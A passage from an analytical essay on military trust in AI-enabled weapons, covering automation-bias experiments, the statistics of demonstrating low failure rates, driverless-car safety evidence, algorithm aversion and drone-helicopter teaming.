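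A wrong assistant therefore lowered people's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, and a correct one raised it by about 25. Overall, the assistant helped if it was right at least 36 per cent of the time. This is one reason not to treat all reliance on imperfect machines as foolish. But the harm from a wrong answer to a brain-teaser is about equal to the benefit from a right one, which is not true of shooting at aircraft.

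People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers, at 77 out of 100 compared with 65 for those working alone, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers. Without feedback, they had little way of knowing that the assistant had been wrong, like the person in the model who misses the failure on the sixth trial.

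In a second experiment, with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants 30 seconds per question and the rest as long as they liked. Those with the time limit followed wrong advice 72 per cent of the time and those without it 75 per cent, so time pressure made no clear difference. It did make people worse at the puzzles, whether or not they had help. The result is slightly reassuring for armed forces worried that people in a hurry will rely more on machines. It is also slightly discouraging, because people with unlimited time checked the assistant no better than people with half a minute.

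Money and feedback helped much more. In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for the others, though they still followed it more often than not. They also followed correct advice slightly more often than the others did, so they had become better at telling good advice from bad rather than simply more suspicious. Shaw and Nave always offered the money and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown.

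In the first experiment, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a questionnaire about their general trust in AI had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. This supports the common view that trust leads to reliance, but participants filled in the questionnaire after the puzzles, so their experience with the assistant may have affected their scores.

Wharton's research using seven brain-teasers shows that people will adopt a machine's answer within minutes of first using it, on questions where they could have checked the reasoning themselves. It cannot establish the broader claim in Wharton Executive Education (2026), the business school's own account of the research, that AI is as influential in today's decisions as intuition and deliberation.

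### Does knowing about AI help?

If people over-trust AI because they do not understand it, teaching them about it might help. But Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, predicted that complete novices would be wary of AI, people with a little experience would rely on it too much, and people with a lot would rely on it about the right amount.

The researchers tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct. They also measured each participant's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience.

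People with the least background switched their answers after 20 per cent of the algorithm's recommendations, those with a moderate background after 25 per cent, and those with the most after 16 per cent. This rise and fall matches the curve that Horowitz and Kahn predicted. But the differences are modest, and the result for people with the most background is based on few participants, since only 25 answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

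It is also doubtful that the curve measures over-reliance. It counts every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so the low rate among the most experienced participants could mean that they ignored good advice as well as bad. Most participants were also poor at the task. In practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five, when guessing would give 2.5. Those who were close to guessing had good reason to take advice from almost any source.

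The study still suggests that experience with AI in general, such as using apps or learning to program, changes how people treat an unfamiliar system before they have used it. The trust-lag argument leaves this out. An officer's trust in a new weapon doesn't start from zero, and it may start too high if she has used a chatbot for a year and found it mostly helpful.

### Would soldiers behave the same way?

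West Point cadets did the same aircraft task in 2025, in the experiment by Kahn and colleagues described earlier. On the easier questions, where participants could check the answer by looking, cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians of similar age and education. Counting only the trials where the algorithm was wrong, the researchers estimate the rates at 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

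The cadets may have followed bad advice less often than the civilians because their trust was better calibrated. They may instead have been less willing to change their minds, which would protect them from bad advice even if they were no better at spotting it. They switched answers only a little over half as often as the civilians after advice of any kind. The cadets were also better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against 52 per cent for the civilians. Skill probably does not explain the whole gap in following bad advice, because the gap remained when the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to military education.

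Figures on how often each group rejected good advice would help settle the matter. The researchers report that both groups did so in about 45 per cent of trials, but they count people as following advice only if they switch their answer. The comparison has about as many trials as it would if it included every easy question with advice from the algorithm. If it did include them all, a cadet who was right from the start and kept her answer when the algorithm agreed would count as having rejected its advice.

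Cadets also relied more on the adviser when the researchers described it as extensively tested. They switched after 8.5 per cent of its recommendations, compared with 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. The civilians barely distinguished between the two. In this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right, but the cadets could not have known that, and they were behaving sensibly. Kahn and colleagues see the difference as a sign of justified confidence, since a soldier should care whether a system has passed its tests. But the cadets were also relying more on a machine because someone in authority had vouched for it, much as the Patriot crews of 2003 had done.

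Officers of higher rank have answered questions about AI but have not taken this kind of test. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) reports an experiment he ran in October 2023 with officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which prepare people for high command. He used a conjoint design, in which respondents judge descriptions whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. His Modern War Institute article, *Trust but Verify*, explains that he varied nine attributes of AI-enabled military technologies, including how forces would use them, for what outcomes and under what oversight.

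Lushenko found that officers' trust depended on the level at which the military would use the AI and on the kind of human oversight. He also found that officers can support adopting a technology they do not trust. For example, an officer may believe that her country must have AI weapons because its rivals will, but still not want to depend on the current version. Enthusiasm in headquarters is therefore poor evidence that anyone will use the system. Steckler's Apache squadrons left their drones behind, even though the army kept funding the programme for years.

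These surveys covered the relevant people but only hypothetical machines. Lushenko's officers were responding to descriptions, so their answers cannot show what they would do after a month with a real system that had been right every day. In most of the experiments on automation bias, participants did use an adviser and act on its advice, but they were students, cadets or members of the public who risked nothing by being wrong.

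It is hard to say which way this biases the results. Soldiers have more reason to be careful, and Shaw and Nave's third experiment suggests that people check more when accuracy is rewarded, at least if they also get feedback. But soldiers get tired, have several things to watch at once, and may have learned from doctrine to react fast. They also usually have less to check against. The participants in these experiments had a picture of the aircraft, a table of missiles or a puzzle they could work through, whereas the crew that shot down the Tornado had little besides a symbol on a screen, so in this respect the experiments probably understate the problem. Professional training doesn't remove it either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits and concludes that interface design contributes to automation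 bias even among pilots.

### Trust in minutes, calibration through failure

The second premise of the trust-lag argument is that well-founded reliance comes from operational experience. The experiments give little reason to think that people need a long time to start trusting a machine. Undergraduates followed a missile-planning aid on the day they first saw it. Shaw and Nave's participants gave up their own judgement within seven questions, and a single sentence about testing was enough to affect the cadets. A commander who hesitates for a year over a new weapon probably has a reason other than the time people take to trust a machine, such as her responsibility for the result or a well-founded suspicion that the weapon does not work.

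Calibration is harder, because people need to see the machine fail and recognise the failure. A machine that is wrong once in 20 times has a 60 per cent chance of getting through ten trials without a mistake. If it does, the person in the model would trust it at 83, exactly as much as she would trust a machine with the same record that is wrong once in a thousand times. She can distinguish the two only by seeing failures or a far longer record without them.

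This supports part of the premise but casts doubt on the word "operational". Shaw and Nave's participants who received both payment and immediate feedback rejected bad advice about twice as often as the others, and this took only seven questions at a computer. Feedback in war is rarely so prompt, and even the crew that hit White's aircraft may not have known at first what they had done. A simulator could show an operator more failures in an afternoon than she would meet in a career of real engagements. But her instructors would have to know how the system fails to include the right failures, and they may not yet know that about a new AI system.

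## How much experience would justify trusting a weapon?

An operator can tell a good weapon from a mediocre one only by seeing failures or a long record without them. Probability theory gives the required length of that record if each use is an independent trial with the same chance of failure. Neither condition holds in war, but the simple case is a useful starting point.

### Counting clean trials

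Suppose a commander will accept a weapon that fails less than once in 100 uses. A weapon that fails exactly once in 100 uses has a 0.99 chance of getting through one trial, a 0.99 × 0.99 chance of getting through two, and a 0.99ⁿ chance of getting through n. If n is small, a weapon that isn't good enough may pass by luck. To keep the chance of that down to 5 per cent, she needs an n large enough that 0.99ⁿ is no more than 0.05. For any failure rate p, taking logarithms gives:

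n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

A weapon must complete 299 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to show that it is below 1 in 1,000. Dividing three by the failure rate gives approximately the number of trials needed. The confidence level is 95 per cent because a weapon with a failure rate at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20.

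US Patriot units fired in 11 engagements in the 2003 war. Two of them killed friendly airmen, which is consistent with a true error rate anywhere from roughly 3 to 47 per cent. Even 11 engagements without an error would have shown only that the rate was below about 24 per cent. The Army learned a good deal from the war about why Patriot made mistakes, but 11 engagements were too few to show much about how often it would make them.

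Real systems sometimes fail during a test, so testers may decide in advance to tolerate one failure. They then need 473 trials instead of 299 for the 1-in-100 standard, and about 4,740 instead of 2,995 for the 1-in-1,000 standard. Testers can reduce the number of trials by accepting less confidence. At 50 per cent confidence, which car makers sometimes use for components, 693 trials without a failure are enough for the 1-in-1,000 standard.

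The acceptable failure rate depends on how much harm a failure would do and what would happen without the weapon. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) observe in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because sophisticated technology protects its users from the enemy as well as bringing risks of its own. Troops under missile attack might sensibly accept a defence that fails once in 20 uses, and showing that it meets this standard takes only 59 trials without a failure. They might want a much stricter standard for how often it fires at their own aircraft.

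### From trials to years

The wait for this evidence is the number of trials divided by how fast they accumulate:

weeks = trials needed / (number of units × relevant trials per unit per week)

At one relevant engagement a week for each unit, with no failures, the waits are:

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials | One unit alone | 100 units pooling records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 1.1 years | under a week |
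| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5.8 years | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 58 years | 30 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 576 years | 5.8 years |

No commander serves for 58 years, so if engagements are this rare, personal experience cannot justify trust at the 1-in-1,000 standard. A commander who trusts a weapon that much must be relying on other people's records, knowingly or not. Units can pool their records to estimate the weapon's failure rate, provided that they use the same version in similar conditions and report failures honestly.

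The assumed rate of one engagement a week is far too high for some weapons and far too low for others. Patriot's 11 engagements in the 2003 war were the total for the whole US force. Steckler reports that Russia and Ukraine each produce millions of unmanned systems a year, most of them small drones that a pilot flies through a video link. Few are autonomous, but an army that flew a million autonomous drones a year would complete 2,995 flights in little more than a day. The trust lag could therefore be very short for a cheap drone and very long for a missile defence battery, even if the AI in both were equally good.

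Pooling experience from many copies of a system doesn't help enough at the strictest standards. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a flight-control computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see a failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

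### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock (2016) used this arithmetic to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to be shown to be safe. American road crashes killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not prove the cars safe before the public began using them.

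Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly covered that distance. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, and at their recent pace of over 4 million miles a week they could drive 275 million in about 16 months. The company calculates that its cars have had 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers.

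Strong evidence about injuries came much earlier. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a study of Waymo's first 7.1 million driverless miles, which found a rate of crashes with a reported injury 80 per cent below the human benchmark. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites insurance data from 25.3 million miles, with 92 per cent fewer bodily-injury claims than for the general driving population.

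These results are consistent with Kalra and Paddock, who thought a few million miles might be enough to judge injuries if the cars performed well. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so evidence about them builds up much faster. Deaths are harder to judge because human drivers at the 2013 national rate would have caused only about three over Waymo's whole distance. Even a fleet with no deaths would only now be reaching the 275 million miles needed. Waymo's headline comparison combines deaths and serious injuries.

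The figures also come from the company, although it bases them on crash reports that federal regulators require and publish. The human benchmark for injuries includes an estimated correction for unreported crashes. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts see a limitation in the results because the cars drive on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Only a very large error in the benchmark could explain away a reduction of 80 or 90 per cent, but the restriction to mapped roads matters more for drawing lessons about war.

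Armed forces could collect evidence from the whole fleet, as Waymo did, and count outcomes that are serious but more common than deaths. For an air-defence system, these might be occasions when the computer classified a friendly aircraft as hostile but nobody fired. In 1991 people passed on stories of near-misses between Patriot and friendly aircraft, but nobody could calculate a rate from these anecdotes. Car companies also learn about their failures more easily than armed forces do, because a crash leaves damage and witnesses.

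Waymo's cars drove most of these miles while carrying paying customers or driving to pick them up. The public relied on the cars before anyone could prove their safety to the strictest standard, and those trips provided the proof. Similarly, if a commander refuses to use a weapon until its field record is complete, the record may never be completed.

### What a better weapon changes

A more capable weapon still has to complete 2,995 trials without a failure to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, because that number depends only on the standard and the confidence required. But better AI can shorten the expected wait considerably, because a weapon that fails less often is more likely to get through the trials without a failure. Of two weapons that meet the standard, one that fails once in 2,000 uses has a 22 per cent chance of doing so, and one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent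 chance. If testers go back to zero after each failure, the first will need about 6,900 trials on average and the second about 3,500.

Capability helps even more when the test is whether the machine beats a human, because large improvements are easier to detect than small ones. Confirming a 5 per cent reduction in road deaths would usually take 215 billion miles of driving by Kalra and Paddock's method, and confirming a 20 per cent reduction would take 11 billion. The same formula gives about 1.1 billion for a 50 per cent reduction. If crews are known to misidentify one aircraft in ten, 29 trials without an error are enough to show that a machine does better, and a commander choosing between the two may not need to know much more.

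People tend to give better systems harder jobs. A force that would let a mediocre system suggest targets might let an excellent one fire by itself, and would then want a lower failure rate. Demonstrating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000 takes ten times as many trials. Progress in AI can therefore lengthen the wait for justified trust, although the force would be waiting to use AI in a way it could not previously have considered.

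### Evidence from outside the field

The calculation so far leaves out what evaluators learn before the first field trial from the weapon's design, laboratory results and performance in simulation. Bayesian statistics lets them use this evidence to form a prior belief about the failure rate, which they then revise after each trial.

An evaluator might begin by treating every failure rate from zero to 100 per cent as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, she should assign a probability of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ to the rate being below p. She therefore needs 2,994 such trials, almost the same number as before, to be 95 per cent sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.

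Suppose that laboratory tests and simulations justify as much confidence as 2,000 clean field trials would. She is then 86 per cent sure before the weapon reaches a unit, and she needs only 994 more clean trials. If 100 units each have one engagement a week, the wait falls from 30 weeks to ten.

AI can help supply such evidence by generating unusual scenarios, running the weapon's software through them and flagging suspicious answers. At one simulated engagement a minute, a computer would finish 2,995 in about 50 hours. Butler and Finelli found that such accelerated testing works best for systems that make decisions rarely. By their calculation, a system that handled one input a month could in theory meet the one-in-a-billion standard after about 16 days of testing, if each test took a tenth of a second. They warn that a slow system's computations usually take longer than that, and that checking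 each answer can take longer still.

Running the simulations is easier than deciding how many field trials they should count as. The 2,000 in the example is a judgement, and if it is wrong, the evaluator will be confident for no good reason. A simulator built on the Patriot designers' assumptions about anti-radiation missiles might have marked the computer's classification of the descending Tornado as correct. In an extreme case described by Littlewood and Strigini, an evaluator wants to show that a system will probably run for a million hours without failing but can test it for only a thousand. The test can convince her only if she was almost certain before it began.

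One researcher who reworked Kalra and Paddock's problem in Bayesian terms thinks the Bayesian approach is more realistic than theirs, since nobody builds a car without taking precautions first. But in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 thread on a system-safety mailing list, the researcher cautions that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that how confident people can be after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

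A developer's good reputation is also weaker evidence than it seems. Littlewood and Strigini consider a development method that has succeeded on every previous project. If nothing else is known about the method, the chance that it succeeds again after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes in eight attempts, there is still a one-in-ten chance that the next weapon misses its standard.

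Having a human check the machine can also reduce the burden. If the machine errs once in 100 uses, and the human misses one in ten of its errors, a mistake gets through once in 1,000 uses. Testers might establish the machine's error rate with 299 trials and the human's miss rate with 29 planted errors. That is far fewer than 2,995 trials, though it gives somewhat less confidence in the combined result.

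This works only if the human is as likely to catch the machine's real errors as the planted ones. Software engineers have tried something similar, with separate teams writing programs for the same task and the programs voting on the answer. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that ran 27 such programs on a million inputs and found far more shared errors than there would be if the programs failed independently. Some inputs are hard, and a machine and its operator may fail on the same ones. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was even less independent of its computer, because the crew's identification check relied on the same missing transponder reply that had helped cause the computer's error. Shaw and Nave's participants mostly accepted a chatbot's tempting wrong answers, so the one-in-ten figure may be optimistic too.

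### When the old record stops applying

A trial counts fully only if it resembles the commander's intended use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could test a program in one environment and use the results to predict its reliability in another. This problem seems to matter even between similar places. Waymo calculates that its cars have 90 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65 per cent fewer in Los Angeles, partly because human drivers crash more often in San Francisco. The reduction also varies by type of crash. It is 96 per cent for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48 per cent for rear-end injury crashes, so a single average would mislead a passenger who mostly faced rear-end crashes.

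The gap between a test range and a battlefield is usually wider. Steckler reports that the best object-detection models small enough to run on a drone perform about 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Drones must also cope with smoke, dust and jammed navigation signals. He notes that Waymo's cars carry bulky sensors and drive on familiar roads, yet remote staff still advise them in difficult situations.

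Repeating easy trials does little to justify trusting a weapon. An evaluator learns little more from a hundred friendly aircraft returning along the same route with working transponders than from the first few, and learns nothing about how the system will treat an aircraft whose transponder has failed.

An enemy makes this worse by looking for the conditions in which the weapon fails. Suppose a targeting system always mistakes one unusual arrangement of netting for a tank, and meets that arrangement by chance in one engagement in 10,000. It has a 74 per cent chance of passing 2,995 trials without revealing the fault. If the enemy finds the fault and uses the netting in one engagement in five, the failure rate rises to at least 20 per cent. The earlier record was accurate only for an enemy who did not know about the fault. Road users rarely try to exploit a self-driving car's faults in this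 way, which is a good reason not to treat Waymo's success as a forecast for weapons.

Software updates weaken the field record even if nothing else has changed. A fix for one fault may introduce another, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do. On the most cautious view, the count of trials must restart after every update. If 100 units each had one engagement a week and the software changed every 13 weeks, they would collect 1,300 trials between updates, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 430. With an update every four weeks, they would collect only 400, and could never show a rate better than about 1 in 130. More frequent improvements would therefore leave less evidence about the version in service, apart from any difficulty crews had keeping up with the changes.

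Restarting the count of experience after every update is usually too harsh, since most updates leave most of a program unchanged. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 80 per cent in the study of its first 7.1 million miles and is 82 per cent in the latest figures, which presumably cover many versions of its software. The methods of comparison have changed somewhat, but there is no sign that updates have undone the cars' advantage. Waymo still seeks new evidence after larger changes. When it began putting its system into a new model of car, the Hyundai IONIQ 5, in 2026, it put a specialist on board while it validated the combination.

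A weapon's design partly determines how much of its old record still applies after an update. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple parts of a system. The makers of an air-defence weapon could update its recognition software every month but leave unchanged a small program that blocks any shot at an aircraft giving the correct friendly reply. That program could build up a record over years, although it would not have saved the Tornado, which gave no reply.

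## Would better performance make commanders trust a weapon sooner?

A commander may not judge a weapon's record as a statistician would. She might trust a good weapon before its record justifies it, or drop it after a single failure that the record easily outweighs. Improving the AI may therefore change her trust in it faster or more slowly than a statistical calculation would predict.

### Why a better weapon might win trust faster

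Good evidence suggests that better performance makes people trust machines more. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock et al., 2011) combined the results of 10 correlational studies and 11 experiments. Characteristics of the robot, especially its performance, had the strongest association with trust. The robot's surroundings had a moderate association, and there was little evidence that characteristics of the person mattered. Across all the factors, the average correlation with trust was 0.26. In the experiments, which deliberately changed a factor, trust shifted by an average of 0.71 standard deviations, enough to put the average person in the better condition above about three-quarters of the people in the other. These averages don't isolate performance, and they measure how much people felt they trusted a robot, which is easier to change than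 their willingness to risk lives on it.

People also often prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reviews this work and cites a finding that people's willingness to rely on an algorithm depends more on how effective they think it is than on how uneasy it makes them. If that holds for weapons, a commander who finds an autonomous drone unsettling will still use it once she believes it works.

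In the simple model of trust introduced earlier, better performance could build trust sooner. Someone whose trust starts at 50 out of 100 needs 16 successes in a row to reach 90. A machine that is right 90 per cent of the time has a 19 per cent chance of starting with such a run, compared with 85 per cent for a machine that is right 99 per cent of the time.

A further improvement to 99.9 per cent raises the chance only to 98 per cent, and even a perfect machine needs 16 uses, which take nearly four months at one use a week. Better performance removes the delays that failures cause, but not the time people need to watch the machine succeed. The figure of 16 comes from invented rates, but some minimum exists whenever trust grows a little with each use. A commander can need fewer uses only if she starts with more trust, perhaps because she believes other people's reports.

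### After the first mistake

Some experiments suggest that watching a good machine can make people less willing to use it. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose between a human forecaster and a statistical algorithm. People were especially reluctant to choose the algorithm after seeing it perform, even when it had beaten the human. The researchers attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person after watching both make the same mistake.

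Prahl and Van Swol (2017), cited in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), also found that people relied less on an algorithm's advice after it erred, even when it outperformed human judgement. One proposed reason is that people expect too much of algorithms at first. Another is that they doubt an algorithm can learn from its mistakes but assume a person will.

This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's experiments, in which people followed a chatbot's wrong answers most of the time. But most of those participants never learned that the answers were wrong. The same person could rely on a machine too much until she sees it make an error, and too little afterwards. A weapon's worst errors are hard to miss once investigators have found the wreckage, so commanders' reliance may fall further than forecasters' does. A more capable weapon would make such errors less often,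 but if its reputation leads people to expect perfection, the first one may reduce their trust more.

People avoid algorithms for reasons besides errors, and greater accuracy addresses only some of them. A review by Burton and colleagues (2020), cited in the same work on forecasting, lists false expectations, a lack of perceived control, a poor fit with how people think, weak incentives, and disagreement about what counts as a rational decision. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) adds that people resist algorithms more on subjective tasks, because they think algorithms ignore individual circumstances. An officer might therefore accept a machine's judgement that an object is a missile but not its judgement that the men in a courtyard are fighters.

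Giving commanders some control over a weapon may build trust sooner than improving its performance. A follow-up study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016), had participants choose between their own forecasts and those of an algorithm built by experts. It found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Similarly, a commander who can narrow the area in which a drone may attack might accept it sooner than one who is offered a more accurate drone without that setting. Her adjustments might not improve the results, however. The crew of the *Vincennes* had full control over their ship's combat system and overrode a correct identification.

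Some reluctance to rely on algorithms may be self-protection. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents a mathematical model of a worker whose employer is trying to judge his skill. If he never overrides the algorithm, he has trouble justifying his job, so he sometimes overrides it even when his own information is worse. He does this more when the algorithm is more uncertain, so a better algorithm should make these overrides less common.

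Military incentives may instead encourage officers to rely on an approved system. If the system is wrong, an officer who followed it can say she followed procedure, as Central Command found the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had done, but an officer who wrongly overrides it can cite only her own judgement. How quickly a force comes to rely on a better weapon may depend on whether it punishes officers more for wrongly following the system or for wrongly overriding it.

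### Would troops under fire want a pilot overhead?

The best-known military evidence that performance is not enough to earn trust comes from a survey of about 450 American ground personnel in 2014 and 2015. Respondents included joint terminal attack controllers, who direct air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who help them find targets. Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked which aircraft they would prefer in various situations. When the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high, almost 90 per cent preferred a crewed aircraft to a drone.

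*Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (Macdonald and Schneider, 2018) distinguishes confidence, the belief that a drone can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. A soldier might expect a drone to hit its target and still want a pilot overhead who shares some of the danger. In an earlier article, Macdonald and Schneider had concluded that "building better drones will not solve this problem". *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, disputes that claim. Macdonald and Schneider also acknowledged, however, that they could not tell how much confidence it takes to produce trust, perhaps because the controllers' confidence was not yet high enough.

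The survey also counts somewhat against the trust-lag argument, because experience with drones made little measurable difference. Controllers who had directed armed drones in combat did not prefer them significantly more than those who had not. Controllers who had used drones for a larger share of their missions liked them slightly more, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 31 per cent of the time if experience had no effect. Support for drones was twice as high among controllers who had more contact with drone crews, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The survey cannot rule out a moderate effect, because drones accounted for an average of only 20 per cent of the missions that respondents had controlled.

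*Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), written by a group of officers that included senior drone pilots, disputed the findings. It pointed out that the fires observers were not certified to control air strikes, and that about half of the Marine Corps' controllers were aircrew from crewed aircraft. It also compared the survey with the campaign against Islamic State, most of which took place after the survey. In Manbij, Syria, Predator and Reaper drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes. In Sirte, Libya, over 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger-close", meaning near enough to friendly troops to put them at significant risk.

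Performance explains much of this. A Reaper can circle for hours and its Hellfire missiles have small warheads, so it can hit a fighter in an alley without killing the friendly troops nearby, which a jet's smallest guided bombs often can't do. *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018) had criticised the survey on similar grounds. As Anderson and colleagues summarise it, the paper argued that controllers choose by capability and the crew's skill rather than by a warm feeling.

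The combat record is good evidence that troops will rely on drones in the situations where the survey found most reluctance, but weaker evidence of what they would prefer. The Sirte figure is the share of Reaper strikes that were close to friendly troops. It does not show how often controllers near friendly troops chose a jet over a Reaper. Across the region, drones flew a third of the US Air Force's sorties but made only 7 per cent of its strikes in 2015 and 9 per cent in 2016, although they helped to find or track the target in most of the other strikes. The officers who cite these figures also have an interest in defending their profession.

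Each side may be right about a different period. The survey ended in early 2015, when many controllers had seldom worked with an armed drone, and attitudes may have changed as drones proved useful in city fighting. But both sides were discussing drones flown by humans. A controller who speaks to a Reaper's pilot by radio is deciding whether to trust a distant person, so neither the survey nor the strike figures show much about whether she would trust a machine that chose its own targets.

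### When an improvement makes the team worse

Replacing a system with a better one can worsen results even when users are willing to rely on the new one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) showed this in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, using a game in which online workers judged whether objects were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended answers and was right 80 per cent of the time. Workers who accepted its answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. They could instead ask for an answer that was certain to be right, which earned them nothing.

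Accepting all of Marvin's answers earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning which objects, such as blue squares, it might get wrong. They got feedback after each object but could not learn to judge the objects themselves, because the researchers had assigned the correct answers at random.

Halfway through the 150 objects, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For some workers, the update removed old errors without adding new ones, so that Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers did better than they would have without the update. For others, Marvin began to fail on objects it had got right before. They did worse than they would have with the less accurate version, because they had to learn Marvin's weaknesses again.

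The payoffs make the reason clear. Over 100 objects, a worker who knows exactly where the old Marvin fails accepts its 80 right answers and earns $3.20. Suppose an update fixes all 20 old errors but introduces 15 new ones, and she does not notice. She still rejects Marvin's answers on the 20 objects where it used to fail, and accepts the other 80, of which 15 are now wrong:

(65 × 4 cents) − (15 × 16 cents) = 20 cents

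Once she has learned the new pattern, she can earn $3.40. The better AI therefore earns a worker 20 cents more if she understands it, but costs her $3 if she relies on what she knew about the old one.

Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. In the example above it is 65 out of 80, or 81 per cent. They also trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults, then trained new versions on 25 times as much data. The new versions were more accurate overall, but their compatibility was only 40 to 76 per cent. Most software updates probably change a system less than this retraining did. Still, models are ordinarily trained for accuracy, regardless of whether their errors are new.

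Developers can make updates more compatible by penalising new errors during training. In these tests, this reduced accuracy only slightly at first, but beyond a certain point each further gain in compatibility reduced it more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) later tailored updates to individual users, and the benefits varied widely between them. Armed forces could require compatibility in their contracts, and would probably get software that was slightly less accurate but that crews could use well from the first day.

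A Patriot crew would be in a worse position than the workers who partnered with Marvin. The workers saw the result of every decision and could relearn the pattern within a few dozen objects. An air-defence crew might go months without an engagement and then discover the new weakness by shooting at a friendly aircraft. However, a manufacturer that knew what had changed could tell the crews, which the game's designers did not do for the workers.

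### Helicopters and drones

The US Army's attempts to team Apache helicopters with drones show both how performance wins trust and why that trust may not spread. In Iraq in 2006, an aviation brigade paired Apaches with the drones of a unit called Task Force ODIN. The brigade's commander, A.T. Ball, told Steckler that 80 per cent of missions succeeded when either worked alone, and as many as 95 per cent when they worked together. He counted a mission as successful if it killed the enemy without American casualties.

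These are a commander's figures for his own unit, without a count of missions to support them. The brigade also made changes beyond using the drones. *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (Steckler, 2026) describes how it kept modifying the drones' hardware and software, and fitted some to relay radio messages where ground towers could not reach. But the results convinced people who saw them. Jamie LaValley, then an Apache pilot, thought he was watching the future of warfare.

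Ball passed his lessons to the Army's leaders, but they kept treating drones as aids for helicopter pilots. He blames vested interests in the status quo. The crews who flew the missions trusted the drones because they had performed well, but the people who decided what to buy and how to organise units had not been there, and some had built their careers on helicopters. Better drones would not have removed that obstacle. CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026) makes a similar diagnosis of military AI in general, blaming slow bureaucracy, slow purchasing and cultures that resist change.

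When the Army took up teaming again in the following decade, it chose the Shadow, an unarmed drone that was familiar, available and cheaper than an armed one. The Shadow was slow to launch, had trouble with bad weather, was as loud as a lawnmower and needed a runway, which soldiers sometimes had to build. The cockpit link worked badly, partly because of where the antennas were. One company commander said his unit left its Shadows behind because it already had more reliable and more lethal surveillance aircraft in the theatre.

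Those crews had calibrated trust, so a better drone would probably have changed their minds. But their judgement also depended on the drone's job. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, recalled that infantry units valued the aircraft for simple reconnaissance, while aviation units saw it as a liability. The Shadow's reputation could suffer when it had to work alongside helicopters, even if its performance stayed the same.

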